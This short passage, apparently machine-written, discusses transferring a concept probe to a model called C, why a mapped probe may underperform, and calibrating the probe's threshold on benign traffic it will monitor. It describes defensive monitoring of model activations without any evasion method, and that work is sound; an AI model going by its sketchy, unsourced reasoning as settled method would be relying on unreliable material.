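The native probe on model C used the same 300 prompts, so neither the labels nor their number can explain the loss. The map may be poor, or model C may represent the concept differently. Since the team still has the prompts, it uses the native probe on model C. If the prompts were private, the team would try new anchor texts or another layer before writing more labelled prompts. For both models, it sets the threshold on benign requests from the traffic the probe will monitor.
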